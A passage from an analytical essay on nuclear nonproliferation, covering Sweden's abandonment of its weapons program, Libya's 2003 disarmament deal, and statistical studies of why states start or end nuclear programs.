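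Jonter treats this change in public opinion as one reason the politicians turned against the bomb. But the first poll was taken before AMSA existed and the second years after the party leaders' compromise, so the polls do not show whether politicians followed public opinion or shaped it. Each probably influenced the other. By 1965, a government that proposed to build the bomb would have faced an electorate opposed to it by four to one.

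### Why the armed forces lost interest

In 1956 military planners gave Swedish nuclear weapons their highest priority. As late as 1962 the study group that preferred Marviken wrote that the weapons' benefits outweighed their risks, and recommended acquiring them unless governments agreed on an international ban. Three years later the commander-in-chief called the matter political and asked only for money to continue research.

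One reason was a change in American nuclear doctrine. In the 1950s the United States planned to answer an attack with massive nuclear retaliation at the start of a war. The Kennedy administration moved away from this plan, and Swedish planners began to think that a war would involve fewer nuclear weapons, used as circumstances required. A battlefield weapon therefore seemed less essential, although most senior officers still wanted to keep the option.

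The armed services also competed for money, and all three came to see the nuclear program as a threat to equipment they already wanted. The army and the navy expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear funds. The air force had other expensive plans, including a new fighter aircraft, and its officers feared that the bomb would force them to cut or cancel the fighter.

The 1962 study group thought Sweden could afford the arsenal. It estimated that 100 weapons and the means to deliver them would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, or 2.7 to 5 per cent of the defence budget depending on the timetable, and saw no risk of significant cuts to other weapons. These figures weaken Cole's claim in *Atomic Bombast* (1996) that Sweden could not pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons at once. It probably could have, but the group was recommending the weapons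 and had reason to make them look cheap. The group also gave the cost as a share of the whole defence budget, while the officers worried about particular projects.

In 1965 some planners made a last attempt to shorten the time Sweden would need to build bombs once it decided to. They proposed spending 50 million kronor on construction work and stocks of raw materials, including heavy water. FOA then asked for 6 million kronor for related research. The government granted 3 million, and only for other defence studies, and parliament agreed in 1966. Jonter regards this refusal as the practical end of the program.

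Parliament made the decision not to build a nuclear weapon official in the 1968 defence bill. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that August and ratified it in January 1970, and FOA ended its plutonium work by 1972. FOA had used only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all its research, while one bomb of the 1955 design needed about 6 kilograms.

### Cheap uranium and American missiles

At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium. This made light-water reactors much cheaper to run, and Swedish industry had little reason to persist with heavy water and expensive domestic uranium. The change made both the fuel and the reactors less suitable for a bomb, because buyers had to promise not to use the enriched uranium for weapons, and weapons-grade plutonium is harder to obtain from a light-water reactor's used fuel.

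American uranium also made the heavy-water reactors Sweden had already planned less useful for a weapons program. By the early 1960s, the first fuel for the Marviken reactor, which never went on to produce power, was likely to be enriched uranium from the United States. Using it would bring American inspection. The operators could have switched to Swedish natural uranium later, but a military memorandum warned that this would be slow, costly and hard to conceal.

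Swedish officials suspected that the low price was a political tactic. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, a chemist at FOA, asked Glenn Seaborg, head of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, whether it was. Seaborg denied any political motive and said he found it hard to see why Sweden insisted on natural uranium. He then asked whether Sweden was planning to build nuclear weapons. Rydberg said it had no such program, though its protection research would be useful if it ever decided to build them. Seaborg replied that the United States took an extremely negative view of that possibility. In 2001 Jonter thought the price was probably part of a policy against proliferation but left the question open, while in his 2019 article he states it as fact.

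The two countries' military ties gave Washington further influence. In the late 1950s the United States allowed Sweden to buy American missile systems and make them under licence. By 1960 its firm policy was to oppose a Swedish bomb, because American officials feared that if a peaceful democracy acquired one, many other states would follow. They also preferred that Sweden spend its money on conventional forces, which would help the West in a war.

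A National Security Council document of 1960 stated that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or UN response, if the Soviet bloc attacked it alone. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government this. But Swedish commanders dealt directly with their American counterparts, and they seem to have concluded that the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary now covered Sweden. The passage Jonter quotes promises assistance but does not mention nuclear weapons, so the officers were counting on more than it offered. Cole, in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, calls the reasoning "most astonishing". Even so, the belief made it easier for officers and Conservative politicians to give up the bomb without feeling that they had left the country undefended.

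### How much did American pressure and security matter?

Jonter has given several explanations for why Sweden stopped short of a nuclear weapon. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) lists public opposition, the conflict between civilian and military goals, American policy and stronger international norms. In 2019 he added that it was hard to imagine the outcome without Erlander's skill. His Japanese paper traces the outcome to the decision to put the weapons work inside the civilian power program. This slowed the weapons work, giving domestic opponents time to organise and the international movement against proliferation time to grow. It also made Sweden dependent on American technology. A review in *Connections* of his 2016 book presents that dependence, and the leverage it gave the United States, as his central argument.

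Sweden's doubts about the bomb seem to have preceded American pressure, which suggests that the pressure was not the main cause. Erlander postponed the decision in 1956 and was privately turning against the bomb in 1957, before Washington had settled on a firm policy and probably before it cut the price of uranium. Sweden also still had another route to the bomb, a reactor built only for plutonium. In 1965 military planners estimated that the whole program, including 100 weapons and their delivery systems, would cost just under 2 billion kronor.

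American policy prevented Sweden from discreetly obtaining plutonium for a weapon through its power program, which most Swedes supported. A government that wanted the bomb would then have had to ask parliament for an openly military reactor, which the parties and the public no longer supported. American pressure was therefore effective mainly because domestic opposition had already grown. In 1955, when the armed forces were united and Erlander still favoured the weapon, the same pressure might have led Sweden to build a military reactor instead.

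Cole gives more weight to security. By his account, the Soviet Union warned Sweden that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders concluded that the weapons would make their country a more likely target in an East-West war. Undén had argued much the same, and in 1961 Erlander told him that he now agreed. The argument was reasonable, but Sweden's position between the two blocs was the same in 1954, when Swedlund drew the opposite conclusion. Security alone cannot explain why the leaders changed their minds, although the belief in American help does explain why the officers gave way so easily after 1960.

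Cole and Jonter also disagree about how close Sweden came to building a weapon. Cole argues that Sweden already had all it needed to build an arsenal before 1960, and that politics rather than technology ended the program. Jonter found gaps in the production chain, which are evidence against the first claim. Cole is right that Sweden could have filled them if its politicians had wanted to. But the unfinished work made renunciation easier, because the government never had to order anyone to destroy a bomb or close a working weapons factory.

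### What postponement achieved

In 1955 a vote might well have gone in favour of the bomb, though it might also have split the governing Social Democrats. The armed forces and the Conservatives supported the bomb, and the Liberals, the prime minister and part of his Social Democratic party leaned toward it. In 1957 slightly more Swedes still supported it than opposed it. FOA, the defence research institute, expected a first weapon within eight to ten years, so a program that kept to schedule would have produced one before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed.

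A vote against the bomb in 1955 would have been fragile. Military officers would still have wanted the weapon, the Conservatives could have campaigned for it at every election, and the government would have had no cheap American uranium to offer industry as an alternative. A new crisis with the Soviet Union could easily have reopened the question.

By delaying its decision, the government let support for the bomb fade without forcing anyone to concede defeat. FOA's scientists kept their laboratories, the armed forces came to prefer aircraft and conventional weapons, and industry turned to light-water reactors for commercial reasons. When the government refused to allow preparations for building a weapon in 1966, few people still had a strong reason to fight for one. The delay also did Sweden little military harm, because the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and Sweden was not racing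 anyone to get them first.

Sweden's delay could have ended in a decision to build the bomb. While Sweden waited, its scientists learned more about weapon design, and by 1965 the military thought it could produce a bomb in five and a half years, down from the seven it had estimated two years earlier. The party committee had also made the final decision depend on international events outside Sweden's control. If relations between the blocs had worsened while the public was still divided, these preparations would have let Sweden build a weapon sooner.

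## Why did Libya hand over its nuclear program?

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles, and would let inspectors verify this. Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since a coup in 1969, had struck a secret bargain with the United States and Britain, which had spent years punishing him. Sweden, by contrast, had let its nuclear option lapse over a decade without trading it for anything. American politicians were soon arguing over whether the invasion of Iraq that March had frightened Gaddafi into the deal.

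### Thirty years of purchases

Gaddafi began seeking a nuclear bomb in 1970. He wanted to lead the Arab world and offset Israel's nuclear weapons, and he later admitted his government had not considered where or against whom it would use one. He first tried to buy a finished weapon, but China, Pakistan and India refused. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of how the United States and Britain coerced Libya, he also gave Pakistan between $100 million and $500 million in the 1970s for "full access" to its nuclear program. In return, he seems to have received only some training for Libyan scientists.

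Foreign governments blocked many of Libya's attempts to buy equipment. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, the French government stopped the sale of 20 calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets, in 1973. The Soviet Union sold Libya a research reactor but made it ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty first. In 1984 Libya ordered a plant from Japan for uranium conversion, the chemical step before enrichment. The parts arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and the Libyans did not put them together until 1998.

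*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer 2016) traces these failures to the way Gaddafi ruled. He had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, so no organisation could plan a complicated technical project or check its progress. Scientists often did not turn up for work, and Libya had too few of them to fire anyone. Technicians left some expensive equipment unopened because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the reactor's cooling pipes. Libyan scientists spent the 1980s trying to produce centrifuges and made no progress.

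A. Q. Khan turned Libya away in 1984 because it could not have used his technology, but he later became its main supplier. In 1997 Libya ordered 20 complete centrifuges of an old Pakistani design and most of the parts for 200 more. In 2000 it received two centrifuges of a better model and ordered another 10,000. Around the end of 2001 it paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant, including installation and training, which he was supposed to finish by June 2003. He also supplied a Chinese warhead design. By the end of 2002 Libya had only nine centrifuges working together, and it had tested its machines without uranium.

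### Lockerbie and the first secret talks

The United States put Libya on its first list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1979 and had cut off nearly all trade by 1986. That April, after Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, American aircraft attacked targets in Libya, including one of Gaddafi's homes. From then on he wanted the bomb mainly to deter the United States. In 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking Libya if it had missiles that could reach New York.

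In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain accused two Libyan intelligence agents, and in 1992 the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya until it cooperated, adding some oil equipment to the ban in 1993. That year Libya's economy shrank by 30 per cent, partly because of low oil prices and bad management, and Gaddafi put down an attempted military coup. He had offered to talk in 1992, through a former American official and a former senator, but the United States refused to negotiate until he surrendered the two suspects.

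By 1998 African and Arab governments were pressing for an end to the UN sanctions. Britain and the United States, afraid that support for the sanctions would collapse, proposed trying the Lockerbie suspects before a Scottish court in the Netherlands. The Security Council would suspend its sanctions once the men arrived, while the American sanctions would stay in place until Libya dealt with its weapons programs. Gaddafi handed the men over in April 1999, after Nelson Mandela and the UN secretary-general assured him that nobody would use the trial to undermine his regime.

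Secret talks between American, British and Libyan officials began the next month, under President Clinton. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its programs for weapons of mass destruction. By October it had also offered to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept inspections. But the Americans put Lockerbie first, partly because the victims' families insisted on it and partly because American intelligence agencies saw no urgent danger in Libya's weapons work. The Americans suspended the talks in 2000 for fear of leaks during the presidential election, and the Bush administration resumed them in October 2001. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion.

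### The approach to London and the intercepted ship

In October 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Gaddafi proposing negotiations on Libya's weapons. Libya replied early in 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Musa Kusa, Gaddafi's intelligence chief, took the reply to MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. *They Will Laugh at Us* says it came through Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, who asked MI6 to intercede with Washington. CIA and MI6 officers started meeting the Libyans in April but made little progress. When Gaddafi received them in Tripoli in September, he angrily denied having such weapons.

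In early October the two agencies had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where they found five containers of centrifuge equipment bound for Libya. The ship's papers described the equipment as used machine parts. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who favoured overthrowing Gaddafi and did not know about the talks, planned a press conference to announce the seizure. The CIA's director stopped him, and on 7 October British and American officers told Kusa about the seizure in private.

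Less than two weeks later, Libya let in a team of American and British weapons experts. The Libyans still claimed to want only nuclear power. On 20 November the CIA gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with Matuq Matuq, who ran the Libyan program. During the experts' second visit, from 1 to 12 December, Libyan officials admitted that they had wanted a bomb and handed over the warhead designs.

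American troops captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December. Gaddafi then tried to postpone the announcement, because he did not want to appear to have given in to Washington and feared an American attack if he confessed. Blair spent half an hour on the telephone reassuring him. The foreign minister made the announcement on 19 December, and Gaddafi endorsed it in a single written sentence.

### Did the invasion of Iraq frighten Gaddafi?

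Saddam Hussein's capture cannot explain Libya's decision to give up its nuclear program, because by then the Libyans had already shown experts the program's most secret parts. The capture mainly made Gaddafi hesitate. During the 2004 election campaign, President Bush cited Libya as proof that his policy of using force had made other governments change their behaviour, and Vice President Cheney noted that Gaddafi had come forward five days after the capture.

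The invasion itself is a more plausible cause. Libya approached London before the war started, but by then the United States had 250,000 troops in the region, so Gaddafi could already see that war was coming. In March he told a French newspaper that once Bush had finished with Iraq, it would soon become clear whether Iran, Saudi Arabia or Libya was next. An American official interviewed for *Who “Won” Libya?* (Jentleson and Whytock, 2005/06) thought that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had a "demonstration effect" on Libya.

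However, Gaddafi's actions do not suggest that the invasion persuaded him to disarm. For six months after Baghdad fell, he made no concessions on the nuclear program and kept importing parts for it. He gave way in the autumn, when a growing insurgency was tying down American troops in Iraq and a second invasion looked less likely. He had reacted similarly to earlier threats. Libya's foreign minister recalled that in 2001 Bush warned Gaddafi through Algeria's president that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Gaddafi did not get rid of them. Libya paid Khan for the enrichment plant at about the same time.

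*They Will Laugh at Us* attributes Libya's delay to Gaddafi's fear that the United States would attack him even if he disarmed, so each new threat also gave him a reason to keep the program. The title comes from a remark Gaddafi made to his foreign minister, predicting that the Americans would use a confession against him as they had used the accusations against Saddam. The explanation is good but hard to test, because any refusal can count as a sign that Gaddafi lacked reassurance. The study also has little direct evidence that officials in Tripoli noticed some of the reassuring signals, such as the exclusion of Bolton and Israel.

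### Limited demands, rewards and economic need

The American political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock credit diplomacy backed by pressure for Libya's decision. In their view, such a strategy needs three things. Its aims must be modest enough for the means available, which usually rules out demanding that a ruler give up power. The other government must expect a reward for each concession, and it must believe that it will suffer if it refuses.

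Ronald Reagan's administration could credibly threaten force, but it tried to bring down Gaddafi and offered him nothing for changing his policies. The next two administrations limited their demands and won UN support for sanctions, but for most of the 1990s they refused to talk. Jentleson and Whytock argue that only the strategy pursued from 1999 onward combined credible pressure, limited demands, and a willingness to offer something in return.

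Jentleson and Whytock also consider who inside Libya gained from a settlement. Much of the country's oil industry ran on American equipment, and in 1999 the head of the national oil company said his staff were reconditioning parts from junkyards. Technocrats who wanted foreign investment argued with hard-liners who wanted to keep defying the West, and in 1998 Gaddafi publicly sided with the technocrats. Jentleson and Whytock note that this fits Solingen's theory, in which coalitions that want access to the world economy are more willing to give up nuclear programs.

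Gaddafi's offers of 1992 and 1999 support this account, since they came years before anyone threatened to invade Iraq. But economic pressure on Libya was easing by 2003. The Security Council had suspended its sanctions in 1999, and oil revenue had risen from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year from 2000 to 2003. Jentleson and Whytock reply that the remaining American sanctions still kept out the technology Libya needed to repair its oil fields. That explains why Gaddafi wanted a deal, but not why he accepted one in 2003 rather than 2001.

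The purchases from Khan are a bigger problem for their explanation, because Libya made the largest ones between 2000 and 2002, when the strategy they credit was already in place. The 1999 offer may have been sincere, or it may have been meant to cover mainly the chemical weapons, which the United States already knew about. Gaddafi could then have escaped the sanctions and kept his centrifuges secret. *They Will Laugh at Us* describes a double policy, in which he explored a settlement while working on the bomb in case the talks failed.

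The seizure of the BBC China made this policy much harder to continue. Gaddafi's government was still denying the nuclear program in early October, and by 12 December it had handed over the warhead designs. William Tobey, who served on Bush's National Security Council staff, argues in *Intelligence and Policy Community Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2018) that American and British intelligence persuaded the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said that his father was reassured because the two governments kept the discovery quiet instead of using it as a pretext for war. Each man had an interest in his version, since Tobey had worked for the government whose success he was describing, and Saif wanted his father to look like a partner rather than someone who had simply been caught.

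The two explanations are compatible. Economic need best explains why Gaddafi had wanted a settlement for years, and the threat to Iraq probably helped persuade him to open talks in March 2003. The discovery of the shipment best explains why he included the nuclear program that autumn. Libya could not make its own centrifuges, so it depended on a supplier whose network the CIA had by then penetrated.

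### What did Libya give up?

By September 2004 the United States and Britain had shipped everything Libya had bought from Khan out of the country. Braut-Hegghammer has written that Libya's nuclear effort is "better described as a plan than a program", and a program that is making no progress is easy to trade away. But what Gaddafi wanted in return depended on how far he thought the program had come.

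In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer describes interviews in 2005 and 2006 with Libyan officials who disagreed about how advanced the program had been. Some said there had not been much of a program and Libya had done well out of the deal. Others, including Saif al-Islam and Matuq, said Libya had been five years from a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer considers that estimate unrealistic but thinks senior officials may have believed it. Gaddafi knew nothing about nuclear science, and his scientists told him only part of what was happening. American intelligence also overestimated the program, judging that Libya could build a warhead by 2007.

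Saif and Matuq may also have been exaggerating. They spoke when many Libyan officials felt poorly rewarded, and Matuq was describing his own work. The payments to Khan are better evidence, because a government that thought its program was hopeless would probably not have spent more than $100 million on it in 2001 or 2002. Gaddafi probably valued the program then, but by late 2003 he had less reason to, because his adversaries knew about it and could intercept further shipments.

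The United States was also unusually able to give Gaddafi a reason to disarm. Since 1986 he had wanted the bomb mainly to protect himself from an American attack, so he would need it much less if he believed an American promise to stop threatening him. South Africa and Sweden had no comparable offer, because they most feared the Soviet Union, which was not the country asking them to disarm.

### The chemical weapons

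Libya did have chemical weapons. In 1989 and 1990 it made about 25 tons of mustard gas at a factory in Rabta, a quarter of what American intelligence had estimated. When the United States threatened to bomb the plant, workers painted scorch marks on the buildings and burned tyres to fake a fire. Libya then stopped production there, and in 1996 it abandoned an underground plant at Tarhuna after similar threats. Threats of force therefore stopped work at particular factories, but Libya kept its stockpile and continued its research.

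Libya's chemical stockpile had little military value. Libya stored the gas in plastic jugs, many of them deteriorating, and kept more than 3,500 empty bombs separately. It made small amounts of nerve agent but could not produce it on a large scale. In October 1999 Gaddafi was willing to put the chemical weapons under international inspection, four years before he admitted to the nuclear program. He seems to have valued the prospect of a nuclear weapon more than his chemical arsenal.

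Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and crushed the bombs with bulldozers. It was much slower to destroy the gas, and in 2007 it withdrew from a contract for an American incinerator to burn it.

### What Libyan officials expected from the deal

Gaddafi had to overrule people who wanted to keep the nuclear program, including radicals in the regime, parts of the military and officials who allegedly made money from the black-market purchases. Supporters of a deal told him the economy would recover once the United States lifted its oil sanctions, and that Washington and London would provide further support. The Libyans also asked for a non-aggression pact. American and British negotiators answered that Libya had to disarm before receiving any guarantees, though they signalled that they would sell it military equipment. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that it is still unclear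 exactly what they promised.

Libya received much of what it had been offered. The United States began easing its sanctions in April 2004 and lifted most of the rest that September. It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism the next month. In June 2006 Libya and Britain promised in writing not to use force against each other, but the United States never put a security promise in writing.

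Libyan officials were disappointed with the deal. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, their frustration began in late 2004, when the arms sales and security assurances they expected had not arrived and other governments still treated Libya as an outcast. Many of the officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed said they felt cheated and humiliated. The deal had not revived the wider economy, and they thought international bodies treated them as second-class members. Some of these interviews took place before the United States restored relations, so the complaints were partly about delay.

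The Libyans resented the claim that Gaddafi had acted out of fear of sharing Saddam's fate. They had wanted to avoid that impression, but they had accepted an announcement that let Bush and Blair claim a success when nobody could find banned weapons in Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer wrote for the Wilson Center that Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam had told her about one of his father's greatest worries before the deal, which was that giving up the program might make it easier for Western governments to support a popular uprising against him, as they did in 2011.

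## What do statistical studies of nuclear programs show?

Nixon, de Klerk and Gaddafi gave up their weapons programs, and Sweden's leaders let theirs lapse. These four cases cannot show how often governments in similar positions carried on. Political scientists have tried to find out by collecting every known nuclear program, including those that produced a bomb, in one dataset and comparing the conditions under which governments started, continued and stopped.

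### How the studies work

Most of these datasets have one row for each country in each year. The row for Libya in 1995, for example, would record how far its weapons work had gone, whether a great power had promised to protect it, how much it traded and which governments were imposing sanctions on it. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, produced the record of weapons work that most later researchers have used. They divided this work into three stages: exploring, pursuing and acquiring. A state explores nuclear weapons if it "seriously considered building nuclear weapons" without taking major steps toward them. It pursues them once it takes important steps, such as a decision by cabinet-level officials or developing technology that has no other use.

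Researchers use these rows to estimate a hazard, the chance that a state will move from one stage to another in a given year if it has not already done so. The simplest estimate divides the number of moves by the number of years in which a move was possible. This allows for programs of different lengths, including those still running when the data end. A small yearly chance adds up over time. A program with a 5 per cent chance of ending each year has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of ending within 20 years.

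To compare several conditions at once, researchers fit an equation such as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of a move in that year, and each x stands for a condition, for instance 1 if the state has a protector and 0 if not. Each b measures how strongly its condition is associated with a move when the other conditions stay the same. A b of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, p / (1 − p). Singh and Way also used multinomial logit, a version that estimates the chances of several stages together.

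### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical dataset covers 200 program-years, each of which is one year of one country's weapons program, and governments ended ten programs during those years. The average yearly chance of a government ending its program is 10 in 200, or 5 per cent.

The researchers then ask whether an ally's promise of protection made a difference. Six of the reversals fall in the 80 program-years when the state had such a promise, and the other four fall in the 120 years without one. The rates are 7.5 per cent and 3.3 per cent a year, so protected states seem more than twice as likely to stop. At these rates, 79 per cent of protected programs would end within 20 years, compared with 49 per cent of the others.

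The evidence is much weaker than these figures suggest. If promises made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in five. The result is also sensitive to how individual cases are coded, because a government stopped in only ten of the dataset's 200 rows. If a second researcher read the files on two of the six reversals and concluded that the ally had already withdrawn its promise, those two rows would move to the other group. That would leave 4 reversals in 78 years and 6 in 122, and both rates would be about 5 per cent.

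### Which states start programs?

Singh and Way found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they were more economically developed, faced greater external threats, lacked a great power's guarantee of protection, or had few ties to the world economy. The findings on threats and guarantees fit Sagan's security model, and the finding on economic ties fits Solingen's theory. However, having few economic ties could be a result of seeking weapons, because other governments may cut ties with a state they suspect of building a weapon.

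Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, divided proliferation into two stages, having a weapons program and having a weapon, because in practice states have needed a program to get a weapon. Their main article (2007) is one of several that link technical capacity to proliferation. They measured capacity partly by uranium deposits and the numbers of nuclear scientists and chemical engineers.

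Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found little evidence that civilian nuclear power leads to weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 states had power reactors in operation or under construction and never pursued a weapon. Of the 17 states that pursued one between 1954 and 2009, only five had started an energy program first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Using country-year data for 1954 to 2000, Miller found that states with energy programs were not significantly more likely to pursue a weapon, or to acquire one once they had a weapons program. Because so few states pursued weapons, he could have missed a moderate effect.

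Miller suggests that two political effects offset the technical help that nuclear power gives a weapons program. Foreign suppliers and inspectors make a hidden weapons effort easier to detect, and sanctions could cut off the reactors' fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type. Sweden's interest in cheap American uranium likewise worked against its weapons program.

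### Why latency can make stopping easier

Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, treated proliferation as reversible. Their multistate model separately estimates how a condition affects each move a state can make, including the move from having a program back to having none. They found that states with more latency were more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, but that states with programs were also more likely to stop if they had more latency.

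They explain this by the time and money needed to start again. A government that stops its program risks needing the weapon later. That risk is smaller if it can rebuild the program quickly and cheaply, so a modest reward or saving may be enough to make stopping worthwhile. South Africa, which kept its enriched uranium, fits this reasoning.

The higher rate of reversal among latent states does not show whether latency leads to more weapons programs or fewer. Suppose that states without a program have a 1 per cent chance of starting one each year, and states with one have a 5 per cent chance of stopping. If nobody finishes a bomb, the share of states with a program settles at 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17 per cent. If latency doubles both chances, the share stays the same, but governments start and stop twice as often. The higher rate of reversal may therefore include many pauses that governments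 could easily undo.

### Do rewards work better than punishments?

Rupal Mehta's *Deproliferation Dynamics* (2014) examines nuclear weapons activity from 1945 to 2007 and counts nearly three times as many states that stopped their programs as states that kept them. If about ten states kept theirs, the total is close to 40, so she probably includes some governments that did little more than explore the option. Mehta found that political and military rewards were associated with a higher chance of a state giving up its program, while economic sanctions and military force may have lowered that chance.

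Mehta also modelled the bargaining between a government that wants a weapon and the outsiders who want to stop it. A government that places little value on the weapon is likely to accept a reward for giving it up. One that values it highly is more likely to accept if it also expects an attack on its program. Outsiders mostly direct threats and sanctions at governments that value the weapon highly, which are the hardest to persuade. Threats would therefore have a poor record partly because outsiders use them in the most difficult cases.

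*The Right Tool for the Job*, by Petrovics, examines smaller changes within programs. The data cover weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012 and record whether each state's enrichment and reprocessing plants expanded, shrank or stayed the same each year. Petrovics matched these changes with ten policies that other governments had used the year before. The table gives the share of country-years in which a state's plants shrank or expanded, with and without some of these policies.

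| Policy toward the state | Plants shrank, without the policy | Plants shrank, with it | Plants expanded, without it | Plants expanded, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 9.1% | 6.3% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Explicit military threat | 8.1% | 7.7% | 14.4% | 23.1% |
| Use of force | 6.5% | 8.6% | 10.5% | over 16% |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 5% | over 12% | | no increase |
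| Limited defence agreement | 6% | over 13% | | no increase |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best and that coercion can backfire. Offering cooperation shows friendly intent, which gives the other state less reason to want a deterrent, while threats or attacks give it more. Iraq, for example, acquired enrichment technology largely in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

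Some of the differences in the table rest on very few cases. Only 26 country-years included an explicit military threat, and the state expanded its plants in six of them. If it had done so in four, the rate would have been 15.4 per cent, close to the rate without a threat. Sanctions were in place in 208 country-years, and plants shrank in 13 of them, compared with about 19 expected at the rate for years without sanctions. Petrovics reports that the overall pattern holds in regressions that compare the policies together, but a regression cannot make up for a shortage of cases. States that faced force were more likely to expand their plants but also more likely to cut them back, so the evidence on force is more mixed than the conclusion implies.

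Petrovics's measure of rollback differs from renunciation. A plant that closes for two years counts as a rollback, so Iran's 2003 freeze, during talks with European governments, counts as a success even though Iran expanded its program again in 2005. Petrovics connects that expansion with the collapse of the talks and with UN sanctions, but the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, in response to the resumed work. A government can also end a program without closing a plant, as Sweden's did in 1966.

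Petrovics's finding on civilian nuclear agreements seems to contradict earlier work by Matthew Fuhrmann, who linked such agreements to a greater chance that states would pursue or acquire weapons. Both may be right, because Fuhrmann looked at states in general and Petrovics only at states that were already seeking weapons. Civilian help lowers the cost of starting a program, but a government that already has one may cut it back to receive the help.

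Money seems to matter less than security. Petrovics found less rollback among states that received foreign aid. *Deproliferation Dynamics*, a Belfer Center notice for a seminar on Mehta's project, listed military and economic aid as the main incentives she had in mind, but the results of her dissertation point to political and military rewards. Libya's bargain included both economic and security incentives.

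### The programs that never started

Datasets of existing programs leave out governments that considered a weapon but decided the penalties were too high. This omission is central to Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions credible, and the United States began to use them regularly. Miller argues that since then sanctions have failed to stop programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting them, helping to reduce the rate at which states pursue weapons.

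The problem is a selection effect, in which the cases a researcher can observe differ systematically from the others. Suppose ten governments are tempted to build a bomb, and seven of them depend heavily on trade with the United States. When Congress threatens sanctions, those seven drop the idea. The other three go ahead and continue even after they are sanctioned. A researcher who looks only at sanctioned programs would find that sanctions failed all three times, although the threat of them stopped the other seven programs. Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject, in ISSF's Roundtable 11-9, broadly accept this reasoning and point out that leaders consider likely sanctions before deciding whether to pursue a weapon.

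Miller's argument helps explain why Mehta and Petrovics both found that sanctions worked poorly against existing programs. It does not show how many governments the threat of sanctions deterred, because researchers have to estimate how many programs would have started without it. Other things also changed after the late 1970s, including the number of states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Libya only partly fits Miller's claim, because sanctions gave Gaddafi a reason to settle but did not stop Libya's purchases. In an article for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, Miller (2019) advised governments to provide prompt, meaningful sanctions relief once they reach a bargain, and sometimes to also lift sanctions imposed for other reasons.

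Selection may also explain a surprising result in Mattiacci and Jones. They found that the nonproliferation regime, meaning the treaty and the institutions around it, discouraged states without programs from pursuing weapons but made states with programs less likely to stop. If the regime discourages less committed governments, those that still start a program will be unusually determined. A treaty member with a secret program may also be afraid to admit it, as Gaddafi was.

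Researchers cannot easily separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from the wishes of the states that sign it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that the ideal test would assign membership at random, which is impossible. Leaders choose whether to join, and some countries gladly joined because they had never wanted the bomb. If those countries then build no weapons, the treaty may have had no effect.

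Evidence from regional treaties suggests that states with the strongest reasons or the best means to build a bomb are less likely to commit to forgoing one. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li (2008) studied the 109 states that could join a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a group of countries that agree to keep such weapons out of their region. States involved in military conflicts and states with nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. However, states that expected future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to do so. The study found only limited support for the idea that states join because of norms or reputation.

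### How much depends on coding?

Jo and Gartzke's index of nuclear capability, which Sagan criticized, shows how measurement error can affect these studies. If many states with high scores could not have produced any bomb material, an estimate of whether capable states start more programs will mix the effect of real capability with that of ordinary industrial development. Singh and Way's finding on economic development is open to a similar doubt, because richer countries can also afford more scientists and reactors.

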